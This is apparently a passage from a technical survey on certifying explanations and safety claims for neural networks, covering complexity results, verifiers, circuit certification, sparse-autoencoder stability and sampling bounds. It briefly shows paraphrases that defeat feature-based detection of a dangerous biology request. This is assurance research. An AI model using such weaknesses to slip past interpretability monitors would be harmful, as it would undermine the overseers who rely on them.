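A dash marks a quantity that is not in the combination proven hard. A problem that is hard for a combination of quantities is also hard for any subset of them, so if no fixed-parameter method exists when depth and size are both small, none exists when only depth is small. Finding patched circuits is W[2]-hard, one level above W[1] in a hierarchy where theorists believe each level is harder than the one below.

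The guest-list network described earlier shows why keeping so many quantities small doesn't make the search easy. It has four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1. To find ten guests who have all met, we look for a circuit of 57 neurons: ten for the guests, 45 for the pairs, and the input and output. When the list grows from 100 guests to 100,000, the layers get wider but none of these numbers changes. The difficulty comes from choosing among the neurons within a layer, and removing layers doesn't reduce that choice.

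If depth and width are both small, the search is easy, but only because the whole network is then small. A network with five layers of four neurons has about a million possible circuits, so a program can try them all.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small sufficient reason is W[1]-hard in the size of the reason, even for networks with one hidden layer. The guest list again illustrates why. Each guest has a binary input, and each pair who have met has a hidden neuron, ReLU(x_u + x_v − 1), which is active only when both guests' inputs are 1. The output is 1 when at least six pair neurons are active, and the input to be explained has every guest set to 1. Four guests' inputs are a sufficient reason for the output 1 exactly when those four guests have all met one another. This is because, in the worst case, everyone else's input is 0, and six pair neurons stay active only if all six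 pairs among the four have met.

The number of inputs in this network grows with the guest list. Adolfi and colleagues prove that keeping this number small does make the search tractable. With 20 binary features, an assessor can run the model on all 2²⁰ possible inputs and store the outputs. A computer can then easily check every candidate set against every completion, which takes about 3.5 billion lookups.

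### Few inputs and narrow layers

This works because a binary feature has only two values. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study ReLU networks with real-valued inputs in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. One of their questions is whether any input makes the output positive. If the output is positive when an agent would leak a password, the answer "no" is the universal claim that no input would make the agent leak it.

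The obvious method is to have a program check each region of the input space where the same neurons are active, because a ReLU network is linear within each one. With one hidden layer, each neuron divides the input space along a flat boundary. With two inputs, these boundaries are lines, and 1,000 of them divide the plane into at most 500,501 regions. With ten inputs, 1,000 neurons can produce about 2.7 × 10²³ regions. In general, with d inputs and n neurons in each of h hidden layers, the number of regions can grow like n^(hd).

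Froese and colleagues prove that this method is essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that solving the hardest SAT formulas takes time exponential in the number of variables. With one hidden layer, the question is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of inputs, and each further layer raises the hardness by one level of the hierarchy. Using depth as the parameter and limiting the number of inputs also fails, because the problem is NP-hard even with a single real input.

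Researchers often assume that real data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw input. Even if an assessor could use this to reduce a model's inputs to ten dimensions, one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons could still divide the reduced input space into some 10²³ pieces.

A few properties are easier to decide. For a network with one hidden layer and d input dimensions, deciding whether two different inputs ever give the same output takes time of about (d + 1)^d multiplied by a polynomial in the number of neurons. When d is 10, the first factor is 2.6 × 10¹⁰. But the problem becomes W[1]-hard with two hidden layers, and safety cases seldom depend on this property.

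The Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which the output can change with the input, is more useful. If an input's leak score is 0.5 below the alarm threshold and the constant is 10, no input less than 0.05 away can reach the threshold, which establishes a region claim. Froese and colleagues give a randomized fixed-parameter method that approximates this constant through an equivalent geometry problem. But they prove that with two or more hidden layers, even approximating it is hard in the number of inputs.

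Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, limit a network's width and let its depth grow. They ask whether a network with a single input produces a given output for some input between 0 and 1. A fast method can always answer this when each layer has one neuron, but the problem is NP-complete when each layer has four. The problem remains open for widths 2 and 3, although it is NP-complete for width 3 if the input must come from a particular set of encoded numbers.

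The proof stores the values of all of a logical formula's variables as the digits of one number. In base 4, the digit 1 represents "true" and 3 represents "false", so the values true, false, true become 0.131, which is 29/64. The network reads one digit at a time and checks the formula's clauses as it goes, so a longer formula makes the network deeper but no wider.

Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the valid numbers, where the network's output can change gradually. Ordinary binary digits would not work because the first digit changes abruptly at 1/2, which a ReLU network cannot reproduce because it computes a continuous function. Another part of the network, two neurons wide, outputs zero only for inputs close to a valid number, so other inputs cannot produce a false "yes".

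Bournez and colleagues conclude that limiting width alone cannot make verification tractable. Limiting treewidth alone cannot either, because narrow networks have small treewidth. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and many hard graph problems are easy when it is small. In a network of width 4, every connection lies within two neighbouring layers, which have at most eight neurons between them, so the treewidth is at most 7. A network of width 4 can even perform any computation if it repeatedly processes its own output, according to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026).

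### Structure that would help

Small treewidth does help with Boolean circuits, which are built from logical gates. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason for such a circuit is fixed-parameter tractable in the circuit's rank-width, a related measure that is small whenever treewidth is small. The result still holds if the circuit contains a fixed number of majority gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1.

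Boolean circuits are easier because each wire carries a single bit. Four wires have only 16 possible states, which a program can track. In Bournez and colleagues' construction, one neuron carries a number with a digit for every variable in the formula. Rounding activations to 8 bits would limit four neurons to 2³² states, about 4 billion, which a program could still handle. But a layer of 4,096 such neurons has 2³²⁷⁶⁸ states. The limit on majority gates is another obstacle, because a large network has millions of neurons that add up thousands of inputs each, and such neurons behave much like majority gates.

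Ordyniak and colleagues apply the theorem to simpler models, including decision trees, rule sets (where any matching rule decides the output), rule lists (where the first matching rule decides it) and ensembles (where several models vote). The table covers the search for a smallest sufficient reason for one output.

| Model | What has to be small | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | The number of endpoints with the rarer output | The size of the reason |
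| Several trees voting | The number of trees and, in each tree, the endpoints with the rarer output | The number of trees alone, or the size of each tree alone |
| One rule set or rule list | The number of rules | The size of the reason, or the length of the rules |
| Several rule sets or lists voting | The number of voters and the rules in each | The number of voters alone, or the size of each voter alone |

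An earlier version of the work, *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024), also covers ordered binary decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees whose branches can merge. A program can rewrite a diagram as a Boolean circuit, so the search is tractable for diagrams whose circuits have small rank-width.

The entry for a single tree is easy to explain when the output is the more common one. Suppose a loan tree approves most applicants and has ten paths that end in rejection. A sufficient reason for an approval must block each of those paths by including a feature whose value differs from the one the path requires. Two features that block the same paths are interchangeable, so there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of feature. A program can record the fewest features that block each combination of paths. With 10,000 features, that takes about 10 million steps, compared with 8 × 10¹⁷ for trying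 every set of five.

Ensembles are a closer comparison for neural networks, because a network also combines many simple units. One small tree is easy to explain, but a vote among many trees is hard to explain even if every tree has a small fixed size and the assessor would accept any subset-minimal reason. A neural network would be easy to explain in the same way as a small tree only if few units interacted to produce the behaviour in question and each passed on only a few distinguishable values. Ordinary training doesn't aim for this, although developers can train for sparser connections.

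### Testing a suspect set

Adolfi and colleagues show that circuit robustness, whether an output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given group, is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the group. Suppose the company with the password agent wants to make it cheaper to run and has marked 20 neurons for possible removal. The safety case claims that the agent will still refuse each of the 500 test requests, whichever of those neurons the company removes. An assessor can work through four steps:

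1. **Name the parameter.** It is the number of suspect neurons, because the method removes every combination of them and runs the model each time.
2. **Measure it on the model.** Here it is 20, however large the rest of the network is.
3. **Compute the cost.** There are 2²⁰ combinations for each of 500 requests, or about 524 million runs. At a thousand runs a second, they take six days.
4. **Check that the question still supports the claim.** It does, because the test covers every permitted removal on every listed request.

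The cost changes quickly with the size of the set, but a limit on how many neurons the company may remove at once can bring it back down:

| Suspect neurons | Most removed at once | Runs per request | Time for 500 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | about 1 million | 6 days |
| 30 | 30 | about 1 billion | 17 years |
| 60 | 60 | about 10¹⁸ | 18 billion years |
| 60 | 3 | 36,051 | 5 hours |

Removing all the suspect neurons together can miss effects that appear when only some are removed. In the six-node XOR network from the first section, removing the identical pair v₂ and v₃ changes nothing, but removing only v₂ changes the output whenever x₁ is 1. Similarly, sorting 60 neurons into 12 groups of five would cut the work to 4,096 runs per request, but the result would cover only the removal of whole groups.

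The fourth step becomes harder if the safety case claims more. Testing the 1.25 million synonym versions of each request with every combination of the 20 neurons would take about 21,000 years. According to Adolfi and colleagues' table of results, covering all possible inputs requires the number of input features to be small as well. With 20 suspect neurons and 20 binary features, the test would need about 10¹² runs and take 35 years.

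The method also requires someone to choose the candidate neurons first. That is easy when the company itself decides which neurons to remove. But an assessor looking for the neurons that cause an unknown fault has no list of candidates, and there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of 20 neurons in a network of a million.

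## Running an exact solver: the sizes reached so far

Even when none of a problem's quantities is small enough to exploit, a certifier can give the problem to an exact solver and see whether it finishes. The solver only has to succeed on one network and one region of inputs. Researchers have tried this on trained networks since at least 2019, and their results show how large a network the method can handle.

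### Turning a network into constraints

A solver takes the network as a list of constraints. A weighted sum is already an equation. A ReLU neuron with input a and output z adds a choice: either a ≥ 0 and z = a, or a ≤ 0 and z = 0. A SAT solver can handle this if every number is encoded in bits. An SMT solver combines a SAT solver's kind of search with arithmetic on real numbers, and a mixed-integer solver represents each choice as a variable that must be 0 or 1.

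The certifier then adds the permitted inputs and the opposite of the desired property, such as "the output is below 0.5". As in a bug search, a "no" proves that the property holds throughout the region, and a "yes" comes with a counterexample.

A network with 24 ReLU neurons has up to 2²⁴ combinations of choices, or about 17 million. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by calculating bounds. For example, the earlier network for f = (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), then h₂ = ReLU(1 − h₁ − x₃), and outputs 1 − h₂. If x₃ is 1 and x₁ and x₂ can each take any value from 0 to 1, then h₁ is between 0 and 1, so 1 − h₁ − x₃ is between −1 and 0. Therefore h₂ is 0 and the output is 1 for all of these infinitely many inputs.

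Bounds can also be too loose to prove something true. In a network for "x₁ OR NOT x₁", let the neuron n = ReLU(1 − x₁) compute NOT x₁, and let the output be 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − n). The output is 1 for every x₁ from 0 to 1. But simple bounds let x₁ and n vary independently, so they establish only that the output is between 0 and 1. If we split the range of x₁ in half and calculate bounds for each half, the lower bound rises to 0.5. With quarters, it rises to 0.75. Many verifiers alternate between bounding and splitting, and their running time becomes exponential again when they need too many splits.

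### Freeing one feature at a time

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, use a verifier to find sufficient reasons for the outputs of image classifiers. Their system, also called VeriX, goes through the features and tries to free each one, meaning that it lets the feature vary along with all those it has already freed. For f at (1,1,1), the search runs as follows:

1. Free x₁. The verifier proves that the output stays at 1, so x₁ remains free.
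2. Free x₂ as well. The bounds above prove that the output still stays at 1.
3. Free x₃ as well. The verifier finds the counterexample (0,0,0), so x₃ goes into the explanation.

The result is {x₃}. This is the one-at-a-time search from the first section, with a verifier doing each check. Each feature in the explanation comes with a counterexample that shows why the search kept it.

In VeriX, the freed features can vary only within a chosen distance of their original values, so an explanation supports a region claim. If the distance is small enough, the search frees every feature and returns an empty explanation, as happened for one handwritten "0" when each pixel could change by 1%. An empty explanation proves that no permitted change to the image alters the classification. That is the best possible result for a certifier, although it doesn't show how the classifier works.

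A check can also reach its time limit without an answer. VeriX allows 300 seconds per check and keeps the feature if the verifier has not produced a proof by then. The explanation is still sufficient within the region because VeriX frees a feature only after a proof. But it may not be subset-minimal, since the search may have kept a feature that could have been freed.

Wu and colleagues replaced the exact verifier with one that only propagates bounds. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the average time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, explanations grew only from 357 to 385 pixels, with almost no change in time. The permitted change was 5% for MNIST and 0.5% for GTSRB, and bounds alone are often enough when the permitted change is as small as 0.5%.

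A timeout is worse for a certifier who needs to know whether one particular set of features is sufficient. Adding features would give a weaker claim than the safety case needs, so the certifier has no answer.

The order in which VeriX tries the features also affects the size of the explanation. Starting with the pixels that affect the classifier's confidence least gave MNIST explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) improves the order further by using bounds to estimate each pixel's influence. Its method also tries to free whole batches of pixels at once and splits a batch only if the proof fails. Two checks are enough if every pixel is irrelevant, but in the worst case the method needs more checks than going one by one. These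 improvements reduced the time by up to 90% on MNIST and explanation size by up to 38% on GTSRB.

VeriX is much slower than methods that offer no proof. One of these, Anchors, picks out segments of an image and took 13 seconds per MNIST explanation. But when Wu and colleagues overlaid each Anchors explanation on 1,000 other images, only 37 of 100 MNIST explanations and 15 of 100 GTSRB explanations preserved the classification every time. This test was harder because it replaced the whole background, while VeriX's guarantee covers only slight changes to each pixel.

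### Certifying a circuit

A verifier normally examines one network, but testing a circuit's faithfulness means comparing the circuit with the full model. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the two into a single network, which feeds the same input to both halves and returns both outputs. In the circuit's half, components outside the circuit are held at 0. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every input in the region.

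A second construction addresses the objection that 0 is an arbitrary patching value. It runs the circuit on a fixed input and the full model on a varying one. For each component the circuit leaves out, extra connections copy the activations from the model into the circuit. A proof then covers every patching value that an input in the region can produce. A version with three branches tests variation in the circuit's input and in the patching values together.

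Each attempt to remove a component requires a new proof, so the number of checks matters:

| Search | Most checks for n components | For 72 components | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About log₂ n | 7 | A quasi-minimal circuit |
| One pass | n | 72 | A subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic |
| Repeated passes | n(n + 1)/2 | 2,628 | A locally minimal circuit |
| Hitting sets, from groups of up to three | All such groups | 62,268 | A lower limit on the smallest circuit's size if the test is monotonic |

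The hitting-set search looks for blocking sets, groups of components whose removal makes the full model unfaithful. Suppose {a} and {b, c} are blocking sets. If the faithfulness test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain a and at least one of b and c, so it has at least two components. In general, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set. The search collects small blocking sets, and a separate solver finds the smallest set that shares a member with every set collected. If the verifier certifies the solver's set as faithful, it is a minimum circuit. If not, its size is a lower limit on the size of a minimum circuit.

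When the check on a group times out in the hitting-set search, the safe choice is to leave the group out, because counting it as a blocking set could make the lower limit too high. In the one-at-a-time search, by contrast, it is safe to keep a component whose check times out.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the combined test is monotonic under two conditions. The patching region must include the input region, and any activations that different inputs produce in separate parts of the network must also be able to occur together. The six-node XOR network from the first section fails the second condition because v₂ and v₃ are always equal, so no input can combine v₂ = 1 with v₃ = 0. Many trained networks probably fail it too, since their neurons compute overlapping functions of the same input.

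On 50 MNIST images, no certified circuit was smaller than the hitting-set lower bound. Some circuits found in a single pass matched the bound, and the verifier certified some of the hitting sets as minimum circuits. The network had only 34 neurons (the sum of its layers, though the paper also gives 31), yet each image required thousands of checks, which the researchers divided among 14 parallel workers.

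The main experiments used four small image networks. Besides MNIST and GTSRB, they covered CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday objects and animals, and TaxiNet, where a network estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. For each group of three images, one search tested the circuit on just those images, and the other required a proof for a small region around each. The researchers then checked whether the sampled circuits were also faithful throughout the region:

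| Dataset | Components | Change per pixel value | Sampled: size | Sampled: time | Sampled: faithful in region | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

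All the certified circuits were guaranteed to be faithful throughout the region, because the method removes a component only after proving that the circuit remains faithful without it. The certified circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but finding them took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long.

The sampled circuits are a weak baseline, and they scored low partly because the search for them never included altered images. A search that also tested random or adversarial changes might have done better. In Hadad and colleagues' results, 73.7% of the sampled CIFAR-10 circuits remained faithful under a change of 0.007 per pixel value, so their claim that even infinitesimal changes break sampled circuits is stronger than their results support.

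The patching experiments gave a similar result. Circuits found with zero patching were faithful for every patching value in the region in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the dataset. For mean patching the range was 33% to 63%. These percentages exclude circuits whose final check timed out, which happened in 31% of cases for CIFAR-10, so its figures are less certain. The certified searches took an average of three minutes for TaxiNet, 12 for MNIST, 48 for GTSRB and 90 for CIFAR-10.

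A circuit certified over a larger region can include almost the whole network, which makes it useless as an explanation even though the proof is still valid. When the permitted change on MNIST rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the average circuit grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, a permitted change of 0.01 left 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit.

The results also depend on the tolerance. In the main MNIST test, the circuit's score for the correct digit could differ from the model's by up to 2, so the two could still predict different digits. Under a stricter criterion, which required the correct digit to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, certified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons and sampled ones 5.2, and 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

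### Replacement networks inside language models

Single neurons in a language model often respond to unrelated things, so researchers commonly train a second network to represent the model's activity in more readable units. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study two kinds of these "interpretable replacement networks". A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activity at one layer from a small number of active features. A transcoder similarly reproduces the output of one of the model's perceptron blocks. The features are learned concepts rather than parts of the input, and another language model usually labels them.

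An assessor who reads the labels is relying on the replacement network to match the model. Ladner and Althoff tested how stable the most active features are when a sentence is paraphrased. They used models from five families and three levels of paraphrase:

- replacing one word with a listed synonym
- replacing every content word before the word under study
- having a language model rephrase the sentence

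For each sentence, they recorded the model's activity under the paraphrases and drew a box around the results, with a range for each coordinate. They then searched the box for the point whose 20 most active features differed most from the original 20. The table gives the overlap between these two lists, averaged over layers. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so it is about 0.38 if 11 of the original 20 remain.

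| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, rephrased | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | – | – |

One example used the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." On the word "culture", four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder concerned biology. The researchers built a box from small changes, such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", and found a point in it where all four dropped out of the top eight. An assessor relying on those features to spot dangerous requests would have missed this one.

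These results are weaker evidence about real paraphrases than they first appear. A point inside the box mixes activity from several sentences and may not correspond to any sentence. Paraphrasing may also change the model's own computation. GPT-2 predicted a different next word for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful replacement network should reflect such changes.

A replacement network that always showed the same harmless features would have perfect overlap, so Ladner and Althoff also measure the faithfulness gap. This is the largest difference, across all coordinates and all points in the box, between the replacement's output and the activity it is meant to reproduce. An adversarial search gives a lower bound on the gap, and a verifier proves an upper bound.

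The verifier can handle such wide networks because an autoencoder has only one nonlinear layer between two linear ones. After bounding the nonlinear layer, the verifier can multiply the surrounding matrices together without building the full set of possible feature values. For GPT-2's autoencoder, with 24,576 features representing 768 coordinates, this reduces the largest part of the computation by a factor of 32. The median check took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

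The gap for GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1 was below 1, similar to the differences that paraphrasing caused in the model's own activity. It grew so much in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features there can be interpreted meaningfully. The lower bound rose as well as the upper one, so loose bounds cannot fully explain the growth. Gaps also tended to widen with depth in the other models' autoencoders.

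Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set of possible differences. This changes the replacement network but not the language model. The median certified gap fell by about 90%, to around 50, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. But for a quarter of the test sentences, the certified gap was still above 870.

They also tried boxes with the same width in every coordinate, retraining the autoencoder for each width:

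| Permitted change in each coordinate | Median certified gap, original | Median certified gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining worsened the result for the smallest box and improved the results for the others. In the largest box, both limits are too high to be useful, and much of the increase probably comes from loose bounds.

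Even after the autoencoder was retrained, the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 throughout a paraphrase box for only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 features. A feature has this guarantee if fewer than 20 others could match or exceed its lowest value. The remaining features might also stay, but the verifier could not prove it. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number to GPT-2's own fragility. The retrained autoencoder also has only 14 active features on an average sentence, so its "top 20" usually includes inactive ones.

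Each of these proofs covers only one layer. The verifier doesn't propagate a set of sentences through the whole model, because the model is too large and the bounds become too loose. Each box is built from the activity that particular paraphrases produced, so a new paraphrase could fall outside it and not be covered by the guarantee.

Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately and then proving that every possible output of one block lies inside the next block's input box. At GPT-2's layer 6, the current boxes are about five times too small for this. Larger boxes would make the bounds looser, so they suggest retraining parts of the model itself to be more robust. Even a complete chain of proofs would not show that the replacement networks have a feature for every dangerous concept.

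### How far this is from a frontier model

In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva computed exact explanations for networks that distinguished two handwritten digits using one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons. The table compares their work with later work. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* by Bassan and colleagues, the 2025 entry, used the same traffic-sign network as Hadad and colleagues.

| Year | Work | Network and input | Region | Time | What the proof covers |
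|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ignatiev and colleagues | One hidden layer, 15 or 20 neurons; two kinds of digit | Any pixel values | – | Sufficient pixels for one output |
| 2022 | VeriX, Wu and colleagues | Fully connected; 784 pixels | 5% per pixel | 175 s | Sufficient pixels within the region |
| 2022 | VeriX, Wu and colleagues | Convolutional; traffic signs | 0.5% per pixel | 854 s | Sufficient pixels within the region |
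| 2025 | *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | 48 filters; 32 × 32 colour images | – | – | An explanation of one output |
| 2026 | Hadad and colleagues | 72 filters; 32 × 32 colour images | 0.015 per pixel value, around three images | 2,971 s | A faithful circuit within the region |
| 2026 | Ladner and Althoff | One layer of GPT-2 and its replacement | Box around paraphrase activity | 84 s | A limit on the faithfulness gap |

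The traffic-sign network, the largest in the circuit experiments, has about 273,000 weights. GPT-2 has 124 million, about 450 times as many, and Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion, about 9,500 times as many. Both are small by current standards. Developers rarely publish the sizes of frontier models, but one with a trillion weights would be about 3.7 million times as large as the traffic-sign network.

A network's depth is an obstacle as well as its number of weights. Llama 3.2 1B's autoencoder has more than 500 million weights at each layer, but the verifier could still bound its gap because the autoencoder is so shallow. In a deep network, each layer's bounds start from the previous layer's, so the bounds get looser with depth. The number of checks is a smaller problem. GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons in its perceptron blocks, and checking each once at the MNIST network's average of 18 seconds would take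 about eight days. But a check on the whole of GPT-2 would take far longer than 18 seconds, if it finished at all.

For small image classifiers, these methods can support one-decision claims and region claims about slight changes to an image. They do not directly support a distribution claim, because a proof around one image does not extend to the next image. None of these experiments proves a universal claim about a whole network or tests a goal claim.

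None of these experiments verifies a whole language model, even for a region claim, such as the claim that the password agent refuses 500 test requests under small changes of wording. When only a few words can change, testing every version is simpler. A verifier would be more useful for a small part of the system, such as a small network used as an activation probe. It might prove that the probe raises an alarm everywhere in a box of activations, but the assessor would still need other evidence that the model's activations stay inside that box when the agent is about to leak a password.

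## Sampling for a statistical guarantee

An exact solver has to analyze a network's weights, so it can't handle large networks. Sampling works at any size because it only requires running the model, but it gives the certifier a limit on how often an explanation fails rather than a proof that it never does.

### Counting disagreements

A developer might claim in a safety case that the password agent refuses any request whose recipient is outside the company. An assessor can fix the recipient, draw the rest of the request at random, run the agent and check whether it still refuses. If it doesn't, the draw counts as a disagreement. For a circuit, the assessor patches the components outside it with activations from a randomly drawn input and counts a disagreement whenever the output changes by more than the tolerance. An explanation's precision is the probability that a random draw produces no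 disagreement.

Suppose the true failure rate is at least ε. Then n independent draws all agree with probability at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

To keep this probability below a chosen risk of error δ, the assessor needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

draws without a single disagreement. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the assessor needs about 3/ε clean draws:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean draws, 95% confidence | Clean draws, 99.9% confidence | Time for 95% at 1,000 runs a second |
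|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 691 | 0.3 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 6,908 | 3 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6.9 million | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 6.9 billion | 35 days |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra draws, but certifying a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. The number of draws doesn't depend on the number of weights or features, although each run is slower on a larger model.

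The 95% describes the test, not the explanation. An explanation that fails on average once in 1,000 draws still has a 5% chance of passing a test of 2,996 draws. If the test finds one disagreement, it still limits the failure rate, but the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000.

Estimating a failure rate precisely takes far more draws than showing that it isn't high. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use a standard bound, under which ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) draws give an estimate within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, that is about 1.8 million draws.

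For some distribution claims, the assessor doesn't need an explanation. To support the claim that the agent leaks a password less than once in 100,000 requests, the assessor can run about 300,000 typical requests and see no leak. An explanation is more useful when the claim concerns a group of requests that is rare in the records, because the assessor can fix the features that define the group and draw as many examples as needed.

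### Finding a set worth testing

Testing one set of features takes a few thousand runs, but finding the smallest set above a given precision remains hard even with sampling, because there are so many candidate sets. With 100 features, testing every set of ten with 2,996 runs each would take 1.6 million years at a thousand runs a second.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced an early and influential shortcut. An anchor is a rule, such as "the review contains 'not' and 'bad'", that preserves the model's output in at least 95% of draws. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. To save runs, it concentrates its samples on the candidates that could still be the most precise. It keeps the ten best rules at each step, then returns the one that applies to the most inputs.

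On three datasets and three kinds of model, anchors had an average precision of 93.4% to 99.7% on new data and applied to an average of 1.1% to 28.6% of cases. Two of the nine precision averages missed the 95% target. Even an anchor that meets the target can fail on one request in 20, which is far too often for an agent that guards passwords. The target may also explain why so few anchors survived when Wu and colleagues overlaid each one on 1,000 images. An anchor with 99% precision would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving all 1,000.

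*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) compares Anchors with a method that computes provably precise explanations for decision trees. Anchors' explanations were neither precise nor short, and they often included features that the tree had not used for that input.

### Why adding a feature can lower precision

In the earlier example x₁ OR x₂, holding x₁ at 0 lowered the precision at (0,1) from 3/4 to 1/2. The drop can be much larger. Suppose a model has two features, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 9, and outputs 1 unless exactly one of them is 0. We want to explain the output 1 at the input (0,0):

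| Features held at 0 | Draws that give the output 1 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 82% |
| One | 10% |
| Both | 100% |

When neither feature is fixed, the output is 1 if both features are 0 (1% of draws) or if neither is 0 (81%). Fixing one feature at 0 rules out the 81% case.

This can make greedy searches return more features than necessary, whether they remove features or add them. If the threshold is 80%, a search that removes features one at a time starts with both features and stops there, because dropping either one lowers precision to 10%, even though the empty set would meet the threshold. If the threshold is 90% and the model also has 98 irrelevant features, a search that always adds the most precise candidate starts with the irrelevant features, because they leave precision at 82% while either relevant feature would lower it to 10%. It adds all 98 before the two relevant ones and returns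 the entire input.

Bassan and colleagues report that finding a subset-minimal probable reason for one output is NP-hard even for decision trees, although finding an exact one is easy. Averaging over all inputs restores monotonicity, as in the dataset method described earlier. However, how to guarantee minimality using only estimates of precision is still an open question.

A more modest aim is a set of features from which no single one can be removed. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) computes such sets for small networks that distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. Allowing up to 1% of completions to fail reduced the average explanation from 19–30 pixels, depending on the pair, to 9–13, but the search took roughly 60 to 680 times as long.

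A greedy search that stops too early still returns a valid explanation, because it has checked the threshold. The more serious danger is that a certifier might apply the overall guarantee to a subgroup. Even if the agent refuses 99.9% of the requests drawn with an outside recipient, it could comply with every one written in Finnish, provided those make up no more than one in 1,000. In general, a subgroup that makes up a share s of the draws can have a failure rate as high as ε/s. The certifier must therefore test each important subgroup separately.

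### Settling for most inputs

*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) avoids the hardness results by weakening the guarantee. Its algorithm has to succeed only on most inputs, and its explanations have to be short only relative to the average size of the smallest exact reason across all inputs. With this weaker guarantee, the algorithm works on any model and runs in time polynomial in the number of features, that average size, and the inverses of the permitted error rates.

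The algorithm relies on a decision tree that approximates the model. The full tree may be far too large to build, but explaining one input requires only the path that input follows. At each step, the algorithm picks the feature that most reduces the model's noise sensitivity, which is the chance that the output changes when some features are redrawn at random. The features along the path form the explanation. The algorithm then samples again to check the explanation's precision, and returns nothing if the explanation fails this check.

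Noise sensitivity can identify relevant features when precision cannot. Suppose a model outputs the XOR of two of its many features. Fixing any single feature leaves precision at 50%, so a search guided by precision cannot distinguish the two relevant features from the rest. But if we redraw each feature with probability 10%, the output changes 9.5% of the time. Fixing one of the relevant features lowers this to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant one has no effect.

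The theorem assumes binary features and uniformly random inputs. Realistic inputs are usually a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so an algorithm that succeeds on "most inputs" could in principle fail on every realistic one, though the final check would normally reveal this. The bound on explanation size is also very loose. Combining the bounds in the proof gives a limit that grows with the 30th power of 1/ε. For ε = 0.1, that factor is 10³⁰, more than the number of features in any model. The algorithm may find much shorter explanations, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

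### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing uses sampling to support a claim about every input in a region, including inputs that an attacker chooses. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) replaces a classifier with a smoothed version, whose output is the class that the original gives most often when we add Gaussian noise to the input. A small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot greatly alter how often each class appears. If one class appears with probability p, where p is above 1/2, the smoothed output is the same for every change smaller than

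R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

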